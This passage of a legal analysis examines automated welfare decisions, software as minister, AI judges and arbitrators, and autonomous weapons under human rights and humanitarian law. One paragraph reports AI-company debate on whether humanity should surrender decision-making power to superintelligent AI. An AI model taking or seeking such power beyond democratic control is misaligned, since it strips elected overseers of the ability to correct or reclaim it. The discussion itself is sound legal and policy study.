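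Critics also doubt that humans decide better. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared asylum decisions across the United States. At the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that large. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the American law professor Aziz Huq, concluded that the case for a right to a human decision is weak, and that people might do better with a right to a decision by a well-calibrated machine, one whose predictions match what happens.

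Huq's proposal would help more people if the machine is more accurate, but good average accuracy does not help someone whose case the machine got wrong. Suppose officials working without the benefits model would get 12% of claims wrong, and the model gets 8% wrong. Banning the model would raise the number of wrong decisions from 80 a day to 120. If the agency kept the model and half of the 80 people appealed successfully to an official, 40 errors would remain. If only one in ten did so, 72 would remain.

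On those assumptions, a right of appeal to a human is better for claimants than a ban on the machine, even if few people use it. It also has the strongest basis in existing law, since the rights to a hearing and a remedy already require much of it. A right to opt out has less support. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House document, proposed one "where appropriate" but was never binding. An opt-out also suits people who know that it exists and can wait longer for a decision. A complete ban on machine decisions needs a reason that applies even when the machine is more accurate. The law on judges and on the right to life in armed conflict may provide such a reason in those fields, but no general treaty rule yet provides one for ordinary public administration.

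### Whether software could hold public power

Deciding a benefit claim means applying rules that people have made. Letting software make the rules or run a ministry would be different.

Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives, and to vote in genuine periodic elections. In a 1996 general comment, the Human Rights Committee took this to imply that elected representatives "do in fact exercise governmental power" and answer for it through elections. A parliament that passed whatever bill an AI model wrote, and had no practical way to refuse, would not meet that requirement.

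The most plausible reading of Article 25 is that elected people may give software a public task as long as they can take it back. The article cannot forbid every transfer of power to the unelected, because democracies give a great deal of authority to unelected judges, central bankers and civil servants. But a legislature can usually change a central bank's mandate or replace its governor when a term ends. On this reading, even a referendum could not hand power over permanently, because later voters would lose the periodic elections that the article guarantees them. This reading is an inference from a text whose drafters were not thinking about software, and a government could argue that it had kept enough control.

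Albania has come closest to testing the point. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's more cautious decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legally an elected politician kept the power. Someone assessing a particular tender under Article 25 should ignore Diella's title and check whether Rama or an official could reject the software's choice of winner, and whether they ever did.

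AI companies have begun to argue about whether humanity should hand decision-making power to AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand this power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

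That distinction fits Article 25 fairly well, but it becomes harder to apply as a system takes on more tasks. Awarding one road contract is a task, but a system that awarded all of a country's contracts for ten years, with nobody able to follow its reasoning, would be doing much of the work of government. These executives cannot settle the matter by agreement, because the duties under Article 25 belong to states.

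### The benefits case

Some of the 80 mistakes that the welfare agency's model makes each day will favour the claimant. For simplicity, suppose that all 80 are wrongful refusals or suspensions.

The error rate alone does not make the scheme unlawful, since human rights law sets no maximum and officials also make mistakes. But the agency knows that it will decide about 80 people's claims wrongly each working day, or 20,000 in a year of 250 working days. If it leaves claimants to discover the errors, it will struggle to show that its decisions are reasonable, especially when the money pays for food and rent.

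The agency should first check what the statute allows. A law that lets "the authority" assess claims probably allows it to use software for arithmetic. It is less likely to allow a model that predicts dishonesty from household data. That requires a clear rule about which data the model may use and what a high score can lead to.

Next, the agency has to find out whom the errors affect. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 daily claims come from people of foreign origin, and 60 of the 80 errors affect them. Their error rate is 30%, while everyone else's is 2.5%. The overall error rate of 8% would not show this difference. Under the reasoning in the Czech schools case, the government could have to justify the difference based on these numbers alone, even if the model never used national origin as an input.

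The agency should also notify the claimant before it stops a payment, and give her time to respond before it acts on the model's output. The letter should state the fact that decided the matter, such as a second income, so that she can show that it is wrong. She cannot answer a letter that states only "Our system has identified a discrepancy". If she disputes the fact, someone with the power to restore the payment must review her evidence, and she must then be able to go to a tribunal. The two reviewers already have 500 files each and cannot take on this work as well.

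When an appeal succeeds, the agency should look for other people harmed by the same error. For example, if a claimant proves that the model counted her partner's income twice, the agency can search for other cases of the same double counting. The Human Rights Committee has said that remedies should include steps to prevent a violation from recurring. An agency that repaid only the claimant and kept using the model unchanged would have taken no such steps.

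## Whether a judge or arbitrator may be replaced by software

The safeguards for automated benefit decisions depend on a tribunal that can review the case, so it matters whether that tribunal could also be software. The main human rights treaties do not expressly require a judge to be human. The argument that they do so implicitly rests mostly on Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

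### What Article 14 requires of a tribunal

Article 14 entitles people to a fair hearing, normally in public, before a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal" established by law. The right applies to criminal charges and to disputes over a person's rights and obligations "in a suit at law". Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007), suits at law include disputes over social security benefits as well as contracts and property, but not deportation.

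The Committee defined a tribunal as a body, "regardless of its denomination", that has a basis in law and is independent of the government and legislature, or at least has judicial independence in the type of case it decides. That definition does not mention people, but the rest of the general comment is written as if judges are human. For example, judges must have secure tenure until they retire, be protected from intimidation, and not let personal prejudice influence them. In 2007 the Committee had little reason to think about any other kind of judge, so these passages are weak evidence that it meant to exclude software.

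The requirement of independence supports a stronger argument against replacing judges with software. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that a court is not independent if the executive can control or direct it. A judge with secure tenure can rule against the government without losing office. But whoever maintains a program can change how it decides every later case, perhaps through an update that litigants don't know about. If the justice ministry maintains the program, the ministry controls the court. A judiciary could avoid much of this problem by running its own system, but then the judges who approved each update would control how cases were decided.

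### The Special Rapporteur's case for a human judge

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, concluded that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge (*Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, report to the UN General Assembly, 2025).

Satterthwaite's reasons come largely from judges she consulted, who know the work but are not neutral about whether software should replace them. They agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some thought family cases need sensitivity and human understanding. Others thought that only a human finding of guilt respects a defendant's dignity, or that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. She also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which held in 2025 that the legitimacy of justice depends on people believing that "a fellow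 human has truly listened".

The claim that AI cannot reason is the weakest of these arguments, because current models can apply a statute to a set of facts and give detailed reasons for the result. A better objection is that those reasons may not be what produced the result. But human judges also sometimes decide by instinct and find the reasons afterwards, so this counts against software only if its explanations are less faithful than theirs.

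The argument from dignity does not depend on how good the software is. Even if a program convicted fewer innocent people than judges do, a defendant could object that nobody who understands what prison is like had decided to send him there. Other defendants would surely prefer the lower risk of a wrongful conviction, so dignity is a better reason to guarantee access to a human judge than to force one on everybody.

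The report has limited legal authority. The Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts, and their reports do not bind states. Satterthwaite wrote that she "considers" and "believes" that the right requires a human judge, but she cited no decision in which a treaty body had said so. A general comment from the Human Rights Committee would carry more weight, but the one on Article 14 does not address software.

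Many judiciaries have reached a similar view on their own. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an international survey of court rules, lists guidance in Canada and Delaware that judges may not delegate their decisions, and a ban by the High Court of Kerala on using AI for decisions or legal reasoning. These rules make it easier to argue that a fair trial now requires a human judge, but they do not establish a rule of international law, because the courts were instructing their own judges and did not claim to interpret the Covenant.

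### Where assistance becomes delegation

Few courts propose to replace judges outright. A more common problem is that judges still sign every judgment but leave part of the thinking to software. Satterthwaite reports that in a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, while only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines.

UNESCO has since published its own guidelines, with 15 principles and recommendations for both courts and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. The CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* says they put human judgement at the centre of judicial decisions. The guidelines are soft law, and this principle is so general that judges must work out for themselves which tasks they can hand to software.

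CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, issued more detailed guidance the same month. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), also non-binding, allow software to prepare material for a judge but state that judges should not delegate the decision, the legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence. They also state that courts should guarantee access to a human judge and prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions.

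These limits are hard to apply because preparatory work can settle a case. Satterthwaite gives the example of a summary that leaves out or plays down some of the evidence. If a 400-page file contains one statement from a neighbour who saw the defendant elsewhere, and the summary omits it, the judge may convict without knowing that there was an alibi. A rough dividing line for the main tasks would be:

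| Task | The judge still decides if | The software has begun to decide if |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | someone in court can spot and correct mistakes | the case turns on an answer that nobody there can check |
| Research | she reads the cases the tool finds | she relies on a case she has not read |
| Summaries | she also reads the evidence in dispute | she sees the evidence only in summary |
| Drafting | she has settled the result and the reasons beforehand | the draft supplies reasons she had not reached |
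| Risk scores | she knows what the score measures and sometimes departs from it | a high score in practice settles bail or sentence |
| Proposed outcomes | she forms her own view of the case first | she adopts the proposal unless something looks wrong |

Risk scores and proposed outcomes need the most care because they bear directly on the result. According to an analysis that Satterthwaite cites, COMPAS, a tool that some American courts have used in sentencing, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future reoffenders as it was white defendants. A judge who saw only the final score could not have detected this disparity.

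UNESCO has also warned that judges may start explaining why they departed from the software instead of why they reached their decision. CEPEJ tries to prevent this by providing that judges never have to justify a departure and can opt out of suggestions entirely. It would limit software to technical support in cases involving children or imprisonment.

The usual answer to these worries is to check the output, but checking can take as much time as the software saved. A judge can look up ten citations in a few minutes, but she has to read all 400 pages of a document to find out whether a summary left anything out.

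### The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court had to decide whether a circuit judge had let software replace him. A mother wanted her son's health insurer to waive charges for his autism treatment and pay for his transport to therapy. A municipal judge ruled largely in her favour. In January 2023 the circuit judge upheld that ruling in a judgment that included questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

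The Corte Constitucional concluded that the judge, not a chatbot, had decided the case. In his judgment, he first set out his position, the constitutional provisions and an earlier case with similar facts, then found that the charges were a barrier to the boy's healthcare. He consulted ChatGPT only after making that finding. The court therefore found no breach of due process and left the judgment valid, though it widened the order on transport.

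The court still criticised the judge for disclosing too little about how he had used the tool and for not checking its answers properly. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which runs Colombia's judiciary, says in its guide to the ruling that some of the answers were inaccurate. The guide explains that a decision made by AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid, because the constitutional right to a "natural judge" means a human one. Judges may ask a general-purpose chatbot for descriptive information, but not how to resolve a case.

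The court sensibly asked whether the judge had decided before he consulted the software, but its evidence was thin because it relied on the order in which the judgment presented its steps. A judge who asked ChatGPT first, agreed with the answer and then wrote up the law could produce a judgment in the same order. The time of the query and the earlier drafts would be better evidence.

### Why an arbitrator's mandate is personal

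In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private person decide their dispute instead of a court. They usually choose the arbitrator or the method of choosing one. In a building dispute, they may pick an engineer because they trust her judgement. If she hands the decision to a colleague, they get a decision from someone they never chose, and the same reasoning applies if she hands it to an AI model. France's code of civil procedure goes further and allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator.

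The Quebec Superior Court was the first court publicly reported to have annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). A clinic claimed C$1,225,000 from a health authority. The sole arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline, but every legal authority he cited was fictitious. In April 2026 the court found that he had improperly delegated his power to decide, annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint another arbitrator.

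The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add authorities. If so, he used AI at the same stage as the Colombian judge did, but only the judge's decision stood. The best explanation is that, without the AI's contribution, the Colombian judgment would still have had real provisions and a real precedent, whereas the award would have had no legal authorities at all. According to Mayer Brown, the Quebec court accepted that an award could survive "minimal or peripheral" use of AI.

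Other countries might decide the same facts differently. In England, a party must normally show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, so the challenge could fail if the claim was out of time anyway. Under American federal law, courts can set aside awards on very few grounds, and the law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation would be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

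### What the New York Convention allows a court to refuse

A party that wins an arbitration often needs to enforce the award in a country where the loser has assets. The 1958 New York Convention, which more than 170 states have joined, requires courts to enforce foreign awards unless one of a few exceptions applies. Under Article V, a court may refuse if:

- a party could not present its case
- the award decides matters outside the parties' agreement to arbitrate
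- the tribunal or its procedure was not what the parties had agreed
- a court in the country where the arbitration took place has set the award aside
- enforcement would violate the public policy of the enforcing country.

A mistake of law is not one of the listed grounds, so a party who suspects that a model wrote the award would do better to argue that the tribunal was not the one it had agreed to, or that it never had a chance to answer material the arbitrator got from the model.

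If both parties agreed to let software decide their dispute, the loser could not easily argue that the tribunal departed from their agreement. The loser could still argue that an award made without a human arbitrator is contrary to public policy, or that the output is not an award at all, because the Convention refers to awards "made by arbitrators" and its drafters had people in mind. A court that gave priority to the parties' agreement might enforce the award anyway.

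### LaPaglia v. Valve

The best-known American challenge to an arbitrator's alleged use of AI ended without settling whether software may replace an arbitrator. John LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam games platform. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanted to finish before a trip.

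The petition also identified statements in the award that nobody had made at the hearing, including a claim that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror content. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote a paragraph of the award, and it answered that AI probably had. That answer is nearly worthless as evidence, because a chatbot cannot reliably tell who wrote a paragraph. The unsupported statements are more troubling, but people also put things they half remember from elsewhere into awards. Valve replied that LaPaglia had no real evidence that the arbitrator had used AI, and pointed out that his own petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

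The judge dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the dispute did not meet the $75,000 threshold for a federal court to hear it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) explains. She did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether doing so would have mattered. Lawyers can cite the case as an example of how to frame such a claim, but not as authority for either side.

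### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administered LaPaglia's arbitration, now openly offers an "AI Arbitrator". It handles low-value construction disputes argued only on documents, and both parties must agree to use it. The system assesses the evidence and drafts a recommended award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award. The AAA expects the system to shorten cases from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government.

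Because a person issues the award, the AAA can say that a human arbitrator decided the case, but whether that is true depends on what she does with the draft. She has final authority in substance if she reads the contract and the evidence and sometimes reaches a different result from the draft's. If she only checks the draft for obvious errors, the parties have in effect agreed to a decision by software, and their consent has to justify much more.

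California's legislature took a stricter line in August 2026, when it passed SB 574, a bill that restricts how lawyers and arbitrators use generative AI. The governor had until 30 September to sign it, according to Captain Compliance's *California Passes SB 574*, so whether it became law needs checking. An earlier version barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, which would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable, according to a commentary in the Daily Journal. The ban on delegating decisions remained as the bill advanced, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*.

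### Whether consent and a human appeal would be enough

The case for allowing software to decide disputes is strongest when two businesses freely choose it. They can already agree to have someone with no legal training settle their dispute in private, with almost no appeal. If they prefer a program because it is faster and costs less, refusing them does not seem to protect anyone. One objection is that courts accept such limited appeals because an arbitrator has duties, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, and can lose her appointment for breaching them. A program has no such duties, so the institution that supplies it would have to take them on.

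Consent is much less convincing in a standard contract that a customer or employee has to accept. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because the alternative was to give up professional competition. The AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment cases, where many people would have similarly little choice about accepting arbitration.

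State courts raise a different problem because defendants do not choose to be there. The argument for software relies on two passages in the UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on Article 14. The first requires a proper tribunal to determine a person's rights in civil cases "at least at one stage of the proceedings", which suggests that software could decide first if a judge could then rehear the case. The second allows states to recognise the judgments of customary and religious courts, which may differ considerably from ordinary courts.

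But the Committee allows those courts to handle only minor matters. It also requires that their proceedings meet basic standards of fairness, and that state courts validate their judgments and hear challenges to them. If judges had to validate each of a program's judgments, the program would save much less time. Using a program would be even harder to justify in criminal cases, because the Committee regards any conviction by a body that is not a tribunal as incompatible with Article 14. If a program is not a tribunal, an appeal would not cure the conviction.

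Satterthwaite's wording leaves some room for software in civil cases. She calls for "access to a human judge" and says people with small claims should not have to forfeit human adjudication, since even a small sum may matter a great deal to them. A court could plausibly meet that standard if it let software decide a €250 claim for a delayed flight and gave either side a free rehearing before a judge. It probably would not if the rehearing cost €200 or the judge could correct only errors of law.

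The same requirement applies to people challenging the welfare agency's model, because disputes over benefits fall within Article 14. If half of the 80 people the model wrongly refuses each day appealed, the tribunal would receive 10,000 such appeals a year and might well want its own software. It could use a program to sort files or find the relevant regulations. But if the tribunal let the agency's model check the refusals, it would probably repeat the errors that led people to appeal.

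## Decisions to use force

International humanitarian law concentrates on what people must do before they attack, because nobody can undo an air strike, whereas a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit can appeal and a tribunal can restore the money.

### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, and most of them are also custom. They call for judgements of three kinds:

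- Distinction limits attacks to fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, the Protocol requires them to assume that he is.
- Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
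- Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and warning them where circumstances permit. Attackers must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

Software can help with some of these judgements more than others. A camera and a good model can recognise a tank. It is much harder to decide whether delaying an armoured column by two days is worth the lives of five people who live beside a bridge, because military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit. Two careful commanders might disagree, so in *Galić* (2003) the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

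These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, but News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that states have not agreed on specific prohibitions and restrictions for them.

### Whether a person has to make these judgements

The Protocol places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its drafters had people in mind, and some lawyers infer that a person must make the judgements these duties require.

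According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. A user who does not know where the weapon will strike cannot weigh the harm to the people living there.

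Other lawyers argue that a person can have a legal duty and still be free to choose how to perform it. A shopkeeper, for example, owes her tax whether or not she reads the return. On this view, an army may use any method that reliably produces lawful attacks. Armed forces already use weapons that nobody aims at the moment of firing, such as sea mines and the guns that protect warships from incoming missiles. States regulate these weapons without requiring a person to approve each shot.

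Software may also make fewer mistakes than human analysts. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) summarises an article in which Megan Ezekannagha argues that AI leaves legal requirements unchanged and can improve compliance by helping soldiers validate targets. If human analysts would misidentify 8% of targets and the system in the strike case misidentifies 5%, then over 200 strikes the analysts would make 16 mistakes and the system 10. In that case, the duty to take feasible precautions might favour using the software.

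The law governs how people decide to attack as well as what they hit, so a test that looked only at results would not fit the rules on precautions. A commander who bombs a warehouse without checking its contents has failed to verify the target, even if the warehouse turns out to be full of artillery shells.

The law is less specific about when a person must make this judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked whether a person could sometimes exercise judgement before the system selects a target. The most convincing reading of the law is that a person can do so if the facts she relies on will still be true when the weapon strikes. A captain who switches on a missile defence system for 20 minutes in an empty stretch of sea can be fairly sure of that. An officer who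 sends a drone to hunt for military trucks over a city for two days cannot be, because she does not know who will be near the trucks when it strikes.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Lawyers should quote that document rather than the widely circulated December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), because states kept changing the wording until the final evening. The draft is still useful for seeing how the elements fit together.

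The group first had to settle which weapons count as autonomous. On the last day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put two clarifications on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The second was that a system is covered if soldiers give it a category of target, such as "armoured vehicles", and leave it to choose among them, which differs from soldiers picking out a particular enemy formation themselves.

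#### Prohibitions

The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. It also prohibited directing any autonomous weapon at civilians, or using one if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Most of this restates existing law. The rule on effects is the most useful part because a military lawyer can test whether a weapon meets it. For example, if the engineers cannot tell her how the weapon behaves in a crowded street, the army should not use it there.

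States narrowed the text considerably before adopting it. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on late changes to widely supported provisions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes an earlier cut in the July draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and transfer | States would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
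| Targets | States would restrict the weapons to military objects | The July draft no longer contained this limit |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | The adopted text does not refer to design and development |
| Ethics | The chain of command would give due regard to ethical considerations | The adopted text omits this |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |

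The chair explained why he deleted the paragraph in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but changing it to "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so he left the subject for future negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines said at the meeting that they regretted the deletion.

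The last row of the table should be read carefully. When the chair presented the report a week later, he described its standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That phrase could include human rights law, which continues to apply in wartime, so any argument on this point should rest on the exact words of the paragraph.

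#### Human judgement and control

The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law. It then listed measures for states to take:

- Run the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human being assesses what the law requires.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the system can carry out by itself.
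- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself.

All four measures were still in the text that states debated in the final week, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The chair said afterwards that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, so much of the list seems to have survived. But the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which makes the second measure harder to apply. For example, an officer who limits a drone to ten square kilometres may still have little idea what it will do there.

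Human Rights Watch also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and Türkiye's delegate both used the phrase "control and human judgment" to describe the final text, which suggests that this change was not adopted. The difference could matter because an army might argue that a software limit on where a weapon can fly is a form of control, even if nobody is watching.

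#### Accountability

The accountability section of the December draft required states to ensure that individuals can be held to account through a chain of human command. It recommended interfaces that operators can understand, written instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. It also required effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of humanitarian law. In September the chair shortened one of the closing paragraphs to avoid interfering in states' internal matters, which probably weakened the provision on investigations.

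According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued for keeping human control in the text because, without such control, it would be hard to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. This is a good reason to assign a named person to each operation, but it does not show that the person must approve every target, since an officer can also be held responsible for launching a weapon whose behavior she could not predict.

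#### Türkiye's reservation

Türkiye joined the consensus but put a long list of understandings on record. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment do not set a new legal standard or require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as describing only obligations that a particular state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it denied that these formulations reflect settled customary international law.

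Türkiye is right that the report creates no new obligations, because the group's mandate was to formulate elements without deciding what kind of instrument they would go into. Its point about constant control departs less from the report than it seems to, since "context-appropriate" already implies that the amount of control can vary. Its statement on customary law has more effect, because a lawyer who cites the report as evidence that states accept a general duty of human control will have to account for at least one participant that expressly said otherwise.

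### The dispute over a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts all others. It considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiations, but wanted the eventual treaty to do more than repeat existing law.

The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people starts with the rule against attacking anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), an ICRC legal adviser said that the weapons technology the ICRC has seen cannot interpret contextual signals as a person can. For example, a man who stops and raises his arms may be surrendering, or may be about to throw something.

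The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only when the objects are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank will almost certainly still be a military objective when the weapon reaches it, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

The argument about surrendering soldiers depends on how well current systems recognise them, so better technology could weaken it. The ICRC also has an objection that does not depend on technology. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a moral red line. Anyone convinced by this will want a ban even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. But it is an argument for changing the law, and a government can reject it without misreading existing law.

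The United States opposes fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US delegates said in 2025 and 2026 that humanitarian law does not require such formulas and that adopting them could restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This wording has some merit, because "control" is a poor fit for many ordinary weapons. A gunner cannot control a shell after firing it, but she can take care before she fires. However, a commander who sincerely trusts a system she has never seen tested is still acting in good faith, so nearly all of the restraint on her would have to come from the requirement of "care".

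American allies are divided over the wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025.

Russia also opposes new restrictions, but it differs from the United States on control. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that human control is important for ensuring compliance, and that each state should choose the form of that control. He added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm. This position gives Russia flexibility, but it offers other countries no way to tell whether a particular form of control is adequate.

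#### The November 2026 review conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That majority was not enough because the parties decide by consensus. At the review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November 2026, Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda and the United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS. The parties reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

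A News reports that the compromise gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful and said the path to one was still open. Both descriptions are accurate. The parties rejected neither a treaty nor voluntary guidelines, but a single state can still block either.

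States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Countries frustrated by slow progress on landmines did this in the 1990s when they agreed the Ottawa Convention. They would have plenty of support, since 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out. In the meantime, military lawyers have to work with existing humanitarian law.

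### Policing and nuclear weapons

Police have much less freedom to kill than soldiers do. In war, a soldier may usually shoot enemy soldiers simply for being enemy soldiers, even if they are asleep. Under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary killing, a police officer may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. That depends on what the suspect is doing and on whether a warning or an arrest would work instead. A weapon that fires at anyone who matches a profile checks neither, and the ICRC considers that using one in law enforcement would probably be incompatible with human rights law. In its 2018 general comment on Article 6, the UN Human Rights Committee said that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or peace, unless it has been established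 that their use conforms with the right to life.

No treaty expressly requires that a human make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but several nuclear-armed states have made political commitments to human control. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 commitment is wider because it also covers the information leaders receive. If software wrongly reported 100 incoming missiles and a president had six minutes to respond, she would still make the decision, but the false report would have done much to determine it. Neither statement is legally binding, and Russia did not join either.

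### The strike case up to the moment of approval

The commander in the strike case has 200 proposed strikes to review, and about ten of them are likely to be mistakes. Because she approves each strike, the system is probably not an autonomous weapon in the expert group's sense. It might count as one if it can also attack without her approval, since the chair said that capability is what counts. Humanitarian law applies to every strike either way.

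States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software that only proposes targets. An army would still be unwise to skip the review before its commanders start receiving proposals, because they cannot judge a proposal without test results that show when the system tends to fail.

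Humanitarian law requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify each target, but it sets no maximum error rate. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment she has. Suppose a system lists 200 sites as targets, ten of them by mistake, and a drone could reveal eight of the mistakes by watching each site for ten minutes. Checking all 200 would take about 33 hours. If the targets are warehouses that will still be there next week, she has no good reason to skip the check. If one of them is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, she may have to act on what she already knows. If she skips a feasible check, she breaches the duty to verify even if the system was right.

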